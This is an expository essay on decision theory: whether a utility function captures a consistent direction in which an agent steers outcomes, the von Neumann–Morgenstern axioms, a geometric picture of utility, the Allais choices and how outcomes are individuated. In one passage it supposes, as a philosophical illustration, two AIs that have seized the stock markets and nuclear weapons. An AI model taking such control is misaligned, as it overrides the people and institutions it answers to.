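# Does a utility function capture a consistent direction in which an agent steers outcomes?

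## Getting facts right, pursuing goals, and what a utility function is

Philosophers and decision theorists use "rationality" to mean two different things. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, which tends to make them accurate. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) described epistemic rationality as building accurate maps of the world and instrumental rationality as "steering reality", or sending the future where one wants it to go. A person who wants a book may fail to get it because they are wrong about where the bookcase is, or because they know where it is but never go to fetch the book.

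An agent can get facts wrong without failing in how it pursues its goals, and the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has the example of a driver who intends to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that the road he is on leads there, and stays on it. He is not instrumentally irrational, because his action fits his goal and his belief. Whether he has failed epistemically depends on how he came by the belief. If a normally reliable map misled him, his belief was false but reasonable. If he ignored several signs pointing the other way, his only fault is epistemic. In a different case, he might read the signs, understand that he must take the next exit, still intend to reach Memphis, and miss the exit because he is in a rage about a phone call. He would then be defeating his own purpose even though his beliefs were accurate.

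The words "given one's beliefs" matter in the definition. If someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin, mixing the petrol with tonic is instrumentally rational in the sense used here, because it fits both her goal and her beliefs. Some philosophers hold that she nonetheless has no reason to mix the drink, because it won't be what she wants.

Probability theory is the formal standard for rational belief, and decision theory is the formal standard for rational action. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who rates "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". That judgment is wrong whatever the truth about Bill, because A can never be less probable than A and B together. Under decision theory, an agent's choices must be consistent with each other, whatever the agent's goals are. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can carry out the full calculations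 for most real problems, so people can at best approximate either standard.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

In decision theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent ultimately cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Any uncertain prospect, such as a career or a course of treatment, counts as a lottery as long as each possible result has a probability. An agent prefers one lottery to another if she considers it more desirable, and she is indifferent if she considers the two equally desirable.

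The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. The numbers in the table are her utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers each outcome.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
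| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but her utilities are 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home, unlike the first walker. Choosing under uncertainty therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order.

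Those distances come from preferences between lotteries. To measure them, we offer the agent a choice between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits this method to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The first walker is indifferent when the gamble gives her an even chance of the best outcome, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. The second is indifferent when the chance is one in three, since 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second.

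A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers lotteries with a higher average number. The scale has no natural zero or unit. If we multiply all of a walker's utilities by 4 and add 1, her choices stay the same. For the same reason, we can't meaningfully compare one person's 10 with another person's 10.

Most decision theorists now use "utility" to mean a measure of preference, which is distinct from both money and pleasure. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper could not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians after him used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and this older meaning still causes confusion. Preferences need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save her child can have a utility function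 on which the child's survival ranks above her own.

### Three things "captures" could mean

In 2012 Benja Fallenstein argued that the axioms of decision theory describe what it means to steer the future in a consistent direction, and that any agent that does so must maximize expected utility. The axioms are a handful of conditions on preferences (one of them rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function represents the preferences of any agent who meets them. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about whether a consistent direction requires every axiom, and about how much we learn about an agent from knowing that a utility function fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility remains the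 prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but faces challenges from infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

Fallenstein's claim is about how an agent with a direction must choose, so the fact that people often choose otherwise does not by itself refute it. Psychologists have found many situations in which expected utility theory predicts human decisions badly, but a defender of the claim can reply that people in those situations are steering inconsistently. That reply does not settle whether a utility function captures the direction of an actual person or machine, which also depends on what "captures" means.

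In the weakest sense of "capture", the function describes the agent's choices. Economists who accept revealed preference theory are content with this. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes the theory as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility, but it ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from data. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite set of observed choices. Beck, who opposes the theory, argues that such a pattern cannot explain the choices that make it up. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only "she chose it because she chose it".

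A more ambitious hope is that the function might predict what the agent will choose in new situations. Economists often use utility functions this way. They assume a family of possible functions, estimate the parameters from choices among some options, and infer what people would choose among others. These inferences can go wrong even if the function fits every past choice. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi paste because he believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict Sam's later meals badly, because Sam's choice depended on a belief as well as a preference. We need some account of what an agent believes to predict its choices from a utility function, so we can't learn much about its goals without also studying its beliefs.

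In the most demanding sense, a utility function corresponds to something inside the agent that causes its choices. Dietrich and List (2016) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that Starbucks has coffee and his office doesn't. They hold that these mental states are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Most philosophers and decision theorists likewise treat a preference as a judgment that explains choice. This view doesn't require the brain to store a table of numbers. Functionalists, for example, count anything as a preference if it plays the right causal role in linking a person's circumstances, other mental states and behaviour.

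No representation theorem can establish that an agent has a utility function. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that a utility function can represent an agent who does not have one. The choices of an expected utility maximizer also fit a description in which her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and she combines them with her utilities by a different rule, one that cancels out the distortion in her beliefs. Her choices are the same under both descriptions, so they give no reason to prefer either. A defender of the theorems can stipulate that having a utility function just means having the matching preferences, but must then explain why this description is more useful than its rivals. The alternative is to look for facts about the agent beyond her preferences.

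Each meaning therefore needs different evidence. The theorems concern description. Predictions have to be tested in settings other than the one that supplied the data, as work on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, shows. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, yet the models did no better work when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. To test whether utilities cause an agent's choices, researchers have to intervene inside the agent. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's fitted utilities. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for another, and then did the reverse. This moved the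 chance that the model picked a given task between about 1% and about 99%, which is good causal evidence for choices between pairs of tasks. It does not reveal a single fixed set of goals, since the pattern was stronger for benign tasks than for harmful ones by default and reversed when a prompt made the model play an evil character.

### Whether the goal is a good one

On any of these meanings, a utility function represents how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, but not whether her goal is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality in this respect. The theory sets aside which desires are appropriate, so someone who wants to relieve suffering and someone who wants to cause it can both satisfy its axioms.

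On the Humean view, people can use reason to judge means but not ultimate ends. David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought of reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but he held that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be false and reason cannot correct it.

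Hume himself may have held the more radical view that there are no failures of practical reason as such. When a person picks a useless means, Hume blames her false belief about the means, not her intention. John Broome's counterexample is a hotel guest who knows that the building is on fire and that he must go out through the window to survive. He intends to live, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames kill him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is instrumentally irrational. This is a reason to treat instrumental rationality as a standard of its own, whatever one thinks about ends.

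Other philosophers deny that instrumental reason is the only standard. Immanuel Kant held that some commands of reason, such as the command to help a person who is drowning nearby, apply to people whatever ends they have. Christine Korsgaard and others have argued that instrumental reason could not stand alone. If the only truth about practical reasons were that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means, nobody would have a reason to take any means until something else supplied a reason for the end. A Humean can reply that desires supply that reason. James Dreier goes further. He argues that a person who refused to reason from ends to means could not respond to reasons at all, and concludes that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. This conclusion looks too strong, because even if nobody can have reasons without being disposed to take the means to her ends, her ends may not be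 the source of every reason she has.

The disagreement is clearest in the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If what people ought to do depends only on what they most desire, he ought to press the button. Philosophers who think reasons depend on what is independently valuable deny that he ought to, but they can still grant that his preferences are coherent, that a utility function represents them, and that pressing the button maximizes its expected value. Broome instead interprets utility as a measure of how good an outcome objectively is, which the mathematics permits. On that interpretation, the madman's preferences do not determine the utilities, and a utility function would no longer represent the direction in which he is steering.

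## How consistent choices yield a utility function

Fallenstein starts from an agent that has options but no utility function, and works out how it must choose to always steer the same way. It must be able to rank all the options it could face from best to worst, with ties allowed, and take the best one available. So if it prefers A to B when those are the only options, it can't prefer B to A when C is also available.

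An outcome includes only what the agent cares about, so it leaves out details like the position of each atom in the sun. The agent must therefore be indifferent between two courses of action that always lead to the same outcome. Philosophers disagree about how much an outcome may include, but an agent with a direction must at least be able to rank the outcomes it distinguishes.

Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring about, so they also have to rank lotteries. Fallenstein assumes that two actions are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. This is a strong assumption, although most textbooks build it into their definitions rather than list it as an axiom. The argument for it is that the outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so one action can only be better than another by making better outcomes more likely.

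A direction is then a set of outcomes and a ranking of every lottery over them. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz objects that some of these lotteries may be ill-defined if we put no limits on what the agent cares about. For example, "having money without ever having gambled" can't be a prize in a lottery.

Fallenstein's last requirement is Independence, the most controversial of the axioms. A bet illustrates the reasoning behind it. Suppose a host will flip a fair coin on Saturday. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the host has to cancel, in which case you get a book whatever you bet. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and your bet makes no difference if the host cancels, so you should bet on heads. This would still be true if the chance of cancellation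 were 50% or the consolation prize were a car.

### The theorem and its axioms

L ≿ M means the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means it prefers L, and L ~ M means it is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
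|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | L ≿ M or M ≿ L |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle. | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses the preference between them. | L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. | If L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 |

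*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares Independence to cancellation in algebra. If the same term appears on both sides of a comparison, we can strike it out.

According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × u(o),

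where L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L. Each sum is an expected utility, so the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher one. The function is unique except that we can replace it with a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. The outcomes don't have to be prizes. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes, they can be entire courses of events, as long as there are finitely many of them.

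Conversely, any agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the four axioms. It satisfies Completeness and Transitivity because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as great as" is transitive. It satisfies Independence because mixing two lotteries with N multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, which leaves their order unchanged. It satisfies Continuity because, as p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a mixture passes through every value between those of its two parts, so for some p it equals the expected utility of any given lottery ranked between them. The agents that satisfy the axioms are therefore exactly those that maximize expected utility, and anyone who rejects this conclusion about an agent has to reject at least one axiom.

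### Where the numbers come from

The harder half of the proof shows how to build the utility function. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote this half in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step, and illustrated it with a choice between holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village. Suppose the agent ranks them in that order.

We first fix the best and worst outcomes, here Paris and the village. These exist because the set of outcomes is finite and the agent can rank all of them. If the agent is indifferent between these two, it is indifferent between all lotteries, so we can give every outcome a utility of 0.

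Otherwise, the agent prefers whichever gamble between Paris and the village gives the higher chance of Paris. This requires Independence. For example, a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and one with a 60% chance both contain a 60% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. They differ only in the remaining 10%, which goes to Paris in the first gamble and to the village in the second. The agent prefers Paris to the village, so by Independence it prefers the first gamble.

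Next, we find the probability of Paris at which the agent considers the gamble exactly as good as Rome. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. There is only one, because raising it makes the gamble better than Rome and lowering it makes the gamble worse. Suppose it is 0.6. We use this probability as the utility of Rome, and give Paris a utility of 1 and the village a utility of 0.

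Finally, we extend the function to lotteries. Take a lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, a 30% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of the village. Rome is as good as a 60:40 gamble between Paris and the village, so the agent won't mind if we replace Rome with that gamble, which also follows from Independence. The 30% chance of Rome becomes an 18% chance of Paris and a 12% chance of the village, so the lottery is now a 68% chance of Paris and a 32% chance of the village. The expected utility of the original lottery is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68, which equals the chance of Paris in the new lottery.

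In this way, we can turn any lottery into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with a higher expected utility.

The same recipe shows why the function is almost unique. Suppose another function v represents the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between Rome and the 60:40 gamble, so v(Rome) must equal 0.6 × v(Paris) + 0.4 × v(village). If v(Paris) is 5 and v(village) is 3, then v(Rome) is 4.2. We can choose any two numbers for the best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one, but the agent's indifference between outcomes and gambles then determines all the other values.

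### Utility as a direction in space

Fallenstein's "direction" is literally a direction in the space of lotteries over outcomes. With three outcomes, a lottery is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, and these lists form a triangle. Each corner is one outcome for certain, each edge contains the lotteries between two outcomes, and the centre gives each outcome a probability of one third.

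Within the triangle, lotteries that the agent finds equally good lie on straight, parallel lines. One line runs from the Rome corner to the 60:40 gamble on the opposite edge. It is straight because, by Independence, any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. If we mix both ends of this line with a third lottery in the same proportion, the segment between them becomes shorter and moves elsewhere in the triangle but keeps its slope. By Independence, its new ends are still equally good, so the other lines are parallel to this one. Machina (1990) points out in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that we only need the slope of a single line to know an expected utility maximizer's preferences over the whole triangle.

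The utility function is an arrow at right angles to these lines, pointing towards the lotteries the agent prefers. To find it for u = (1, 0.6, 0), in the order Paris, Rome, village, we subtract the mean, 0.533, from each number, which gives (0.467, 0.067, −0.533). This doesn't affect any choice, because when an agent swaps one lottery for another, some outcomes gain exactly as much probability as the others lose, so a constant added to every utility cancels out. Geometrically, subtracting the mean removes the part of u perpendicular to the triangle and leaves the part that lies in its plane.

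We can check that the angle is 90 degrees. Going from Rome for certain to the 60:40 gamble changes the three probabilities by (+0.6, −1, +0.4). If we multiply these changes by the corresponding entries of the arrow and add the results, we get 0.28 − 0.067 − 0.213 = 0, and a sum of zero means the angle is 90 degrees. If we do the same calculation for any other step between lotteries, a positive sum means the agent prefers the new lottery and a negative sum means it prefers the old one.

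The function 2u + 3 gives the values (5, 4.2, 3). Subtracting their mean, 4.067, leaves (0.933, 0.133, −1.067), which points in the same direction as the first arrow. Doubling u doubled the arrow's length, and adding 3 had no effect on it. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) likewise describes utility as a gradient of preference whose length has no meaning.

Only the bearing of the arrow matters, so every possible set of preferences over three outcomes, apart from total indifference, corresponds to one point on a circle. An agent with exactly reversed preferences is at the opposite point. An agent's ranking of the three outcomes only places it within a sixth of the circle, and its preferences between lotteries determine the exact bearing. The bearings of the two walkers with the umbrella, for example, differ by about 11 degrees.

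These angles depend on drawing the triangle with equal sides. If we drew it in another shape, the lines would still be parallel and the agent would still prefer the same side of each, but the arrow might no longer meet them at right angles. Equal sides are the natural choice for treating all the outcomes alike. Durand and colleagues proved that, for agents in general, only one way of measuring distances between preferences respects both this symmetry and the geometry of the space. It treats preferences as points on a circle or sphere.

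Since we can stretch and shift the utilities freely, most of what we might read into them is meaningless. Under u, Paris has 1.67 times the utility of Rome, but under 2u + 3 it has only 1.19 times as much. A negative utility doesn't mean that an outcome is bad, since subtracting the mean made the village's utility negative without changing any preference. The ratio between two differences in utility does stay the same. The gap between Rome and the village is 1.5 times the gap between Paris and Rome under both functions (0.6 against 0.4, and 1.2 against 0.8). This ratio also gives the odds, 3 to 2 in favor of Paris, at which the agent finds a gamble between Paris and the village exactly as good as Rome.

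Fallenstein concludes that utilities represent the trade-offs between lotteries that an agent will accept, and not necessarily how good each outcome is. Someone might feel that Rome is halfway in value between the village and Paris and still give it a utility of 0.6, because they dislike risk.

### The Allais choices

An agent with a utility function has the same arrow everywhere in the triangle, so a step that improves one lottery must also improve any other lottery where the agent can take that step. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this in 1953. People choose between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

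| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Going from A to B adds 0.01 to the chance of nothing, takes 0.11 from the chance of $1 million and adds 0.10 to the chance of $5 million. Going from C to D makes the same changes. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $5 million at 1, each switch changes expected utility by 0.10 − 0.11 × u($1 million). Expected utility therefore rises if the utility of $1 million is below about 0.909 and falls if it is above that. An expected utility maximizer who isn't indifferent must choose either A and C or B and D.

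Machina reports that in several studies the most common choices were A and D. People who make these choices refuse the step when they start from a guaranteed million, but take it when they start from a gamble that will probably pay nothing. Their lines of equal preference in the triangle fan out instead of running parallel, so no single direction represents their preferences.

The choice between A and B includes an 89% chance of $1 million whichever you choose, and the choice between C and D includes an 89% chance of nothing. In the remaining 11%, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. By Independence, the shared 89% should not affect which you prefer. Machina's explanation for why it does is that people who would otherwise have received something very good don't want to bear further risk in the unlucky case where they miss it,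 while people who would otherwise have received nothing are more willing to gamble.

One reply is that people who choose A and D have made a mistake and would correct it if someone pointed it out. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, chose A and D when he first saw the problem and later decided that he had been wrong. But Machina describes three studies in which participants answered similar problems and then read arguments for and against expected utility. None of the studies found that opinion moved mainly towards expected utility.

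The pattern depends on how experimenters set up the problem. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding fragile. The pattern is likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when each gamble is shown as a single list of probabilities rather than a series of stages. Stages make it easier to see what two gambles have in common, so some people may break Independence only because they haven't noticed the shared part.

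In a well-known version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 82% of respondents made one of the two conflicting choices and 83% made the other, according to *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025). The conflict may still be small. Under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of such choices, adjusting the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the choices with an approximate version of Independence. People who make these choices may therefore be close to having a single direction, at least for these four gambles.

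Allais also found a related pattern, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The step from the safer option to the riskier one has the same direction in both pairs but is a quarter as long in the second. About 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with this effect, but *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that the usual test is biased against expected utility when people's choices are partly random. The bias may arise because the shorter step makes the options in the second pair four times closer in expected utility, so a random lapse is more likely to reverse that choice than the first. When researchers instead asked people to value each option, they found little support for the effect in the combined data. The explanation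 based on random lapses applies less easily to Allais's original pairs, where both steps have the same length.

Someone who thinks the problem through and still wants A and D could reject Independence, or could say that the prizes leave out something they care about. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes the second approach and shows that the choices involving $3,000 and $4,000 are consistent with Independence once outcomes include what the person might have received.

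### When one concern outranks all others

Fallenstein does not think an agent needs Continuity to have a direction. People usually object to the axiom because it seems to put a price on life. If you prefer $50 to $40, Continuity implies that you would accept some chance of dying today, perhaps a very small one, to get $50 instead of $40. Fallenstein replies that people accept such risks whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. Continuity therefore looks reasonable for everyday concerns.

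It is less clear that Continuity must hold for every concern. Suppose an agent wants to save lives but won't accept any probability, however small, of infinitely many people being in endless agony. It prefers saving 1,000 lives to saving 10, but if the first option carries any chance of the agony, it prefers the second. No probability of the agony makes it indifferent between the two, so it violates Continuity. Fallenstein sees no good argument that such an agent is steering inconsistently.

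The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent can violate Continuity and still maximize expected utility if it satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Each utility is then a list of numbers instead of a single one. The agent compares lists the way a dictionary orders words, using the second number only if the first numbers are equal. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered this idea in 1947.

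Shakerinava and colleagues worked out the case of a single infinitely bad outcome. It gets the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets (0, x), where x is an ordinary utility. The first number in a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of the disaster. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise leads to an outcome with x = 10, so its expected utility is (−0.01, 9.9). A second plan has a 0.9% chance of disaster and otherwise leads to an outcome with x = 1, so its expected utility is (−0.009, 0.991). The agent chooses the second plan because its first number is higher, and would still do so if x in the first plan were a million times larger. In the triangle, the agent's main arrow points directly away from the disaster corner, and a second arrow along the lines of equal risk breaks ties.

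The way these agents behave over a series of choices gives some support to Fallenstein's view. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent with list-valued utilities has one policy that is best from every starting point, just as an ordinary expected utility maximizer does. But if an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit, its best policy may depend on where it starts and may require it to choose at random. This agent violates both Independence and Continuity, while the agent with list-valued utilities violates only Continuity. So Independence seems to matter more than Continuity for keeping an agent on one course.

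An ordinary utility function still describes most of what such an agent does. Fallenstein calls one lottery "much better" than another if the agent would still prefer it after any small enough change to the probabilities in both. This relation satisfies all four axioms, so a single-valued utility function represents it. In the example, the function depends only on the probability of endless agony. The agent prefers whichever action has higher expected utility, and chooses by the number of lives saved only when the expected utilities are exactly equal.

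Fallenstein expects exact ties to be very rare. With three outcomes, the lotteries that share an expected utility form a line, and two of an agent's few options would fall on the same line only by a remarkable coincidence. Real agents often judge two probabilities to be equal, but usually because they have stopped calculating. Fallenstein argues that an agent who cared so much about the agony should use any spare effort to estimate its probability more precisely, rather than to consider the lives the agent could save. In practice, saving lives would have almost no influence on the agent's choices. Fallenstein therefore doubts that anyone would want to keep such preferences after thinking about them.

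This argument is weaker where the probabilities are known exactly. In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent moves across a grid in which leaving certain squares carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one square, it gives up a large reward to take the safer route. From another square, both routes are equally safe, so it takes the more rewarding one. Ties like this are common in a model whose designer sets the risks, and the second number is needed to predict how the agent breaks them. An agent that has to estimate its own risks will seldom find two of them exactly equal, so a single-valued function will predict nearly all of its choices.

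## What counts as an outcome, and when the claim becomes empty

The theorem's axioms don't limit what an outcome may include, so we can often turn inconsistent preferences into consistent ones by adding detail to the outcomes. If that always works, every agent has a utility function, and we learn nothing about an agent by finding out that it has one.

### Alice, the two AIs and the parent

Fallenstein describes a manager, Alice, who has decided to give her employee Bob the same bonus as last year. Another division then asks her to recommend someone for a new project. Bob would love the project and would suit it perfectly, but Alice can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him. She feels bad about this and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. Her preference between the two bonuses reversed because she was given a third option, which she turned down, and this can't happen if an agent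 ranks its options from best to worst.

One defence is that the request showed Alice that other people wanted Bob's skills, but she may have known that already and simply feel that she owes him something. A better defence is to include the lost opportunity in the outcome. "Bob gets his usual bonus" and "Bob gets his usual bonus after Alice held him back" are then different outcomes, and she can rank one below the other without contradicting herself. Fallenstein warns that if Alice may always add another detail, it is hard to see what she could do that would break the axioms.

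Fallenstein is still reluctant to rule out preferences. People might reasonably object to an AI that has planned their whole lives in advance, even if its plans work. A strict ban on caring how an AI makes its plans might even stop them from objecting to an AI that runs conscious simulations of people. Fallenstein therefore lets Alice care about anything she likes, with one restriction.

The restriction comes from an example in which Alice and Carol each have an AI, with the same preferences and beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but suppose each cares about whether it could if it wanted to. Only Carol's AI could, so the two have a conflict of interest even though their preferences are the same. Fallenstein concludes that the AIs are not steering in the same direction, and that a direction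 may depend only on features of the world, not on who is steering. On this view, "make paperclips if you are Alice's AI and staples if you are Carol's" is a rule that assigns a direction to each agent, rather than a direction itself.

Someone who doesn't want an AI to plan their life must therefore want all AIs to refrain from doing so, not just the one acting for them. Alice can want Bob to get a larger bonus whenever the company could have given him the project and decided not to, but she has to work out whether she really wanted that.

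This rule forbids "I" and "this AI" in descriptions of outcomes, but Alice can use her own name instead, since what happens to Alice is a feature of the world. A single agent can therefore still have almost any preference. The rule does help us decide whether two agents share a direction.

Fallenstein's other case seems to count against Independence. A parent has one old car to give away and two children. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the older child (O) and giving it to the younger (Y), but would rather toss a coin than choose. By Independence, if Y is as good as O, a coin toss between Y and O is as good as a coin toss between O and O, which is just O. So the coin toss can't be better than giving the car to the older child.

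Fallenstein asks whether this parent would be just as happy to consult the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher about which of them behaved better, if both answers were equally likely. A parent who would object rejects an assumption that comes before Independence, namely that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. The remedy, as for Alice, is to treat "the younger child won the toss" and "I chose the younger child" as different outcomes. If the parent assigns a utility of 1 to either result of a toss and 0 to either result of a choice, tossing has the higher expected utility and the parent satisfies Independence.

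Fallenstein does not count the probability itself as part of the outcome, because one child ends up with the car and "each child had a 50% chance" is not a further fact about the world. The parent's belief that the chances were equal is a fact, and the parent can steer towards it, but consulting the teacher would achieve it too. This argument depends on treating probability as a measure of belief. If a fair coin has a physical chance of landing heads, that chance could be a fact about the world.

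Adding detail to the outcomes also creates a problem, because the theorem requires the parent to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one that gives "the younger child won a fair toss" with certainty. Nobody could offer that lottery, and Schwarz worries about ill-defined lotteries of this kind.

### Which distinctions are legitimate

John Broome proposed a stricter limit in 1991. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, but his reasons make sense. We can remove the circle by treating "home" as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative he turned down. Maurice then ranks staying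 at home when he could have gone to Rome first, visiting Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering last.

If outcomes can be split this way, the preferences of anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be made transitive, so Transitivity no longer forbids anything. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, although all he wants is a high return. His preferences become transitive if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

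Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Maurice can count staying at home as a different outcome when it is cowardly, because cowardice makes it worse. Herb can't distinguish choosing Fiat shares when Volkswagen is on the list from choosing them when it isn't, because Volkswagen's presence doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn. Fallenstein includes in an outcome whatever the agent cares about, while Broome includes only what the agent could rationally care about.

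This gives up the Humean view that reason cannot criticize an individual preference. Broome thinks that a Humean who keeps this view has to accept any pattern of choices as rational. Mamou disagrees in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that decision theory starts by assuming that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory to judge whether a description is good.

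Broome's principle is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for turning down the real mountains. If this feeling justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, then Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available should too. If it doesn't, we need to explain why cowardice counts and silliness doesn't. It seems we can explain this only if we already know which preferences are rational.

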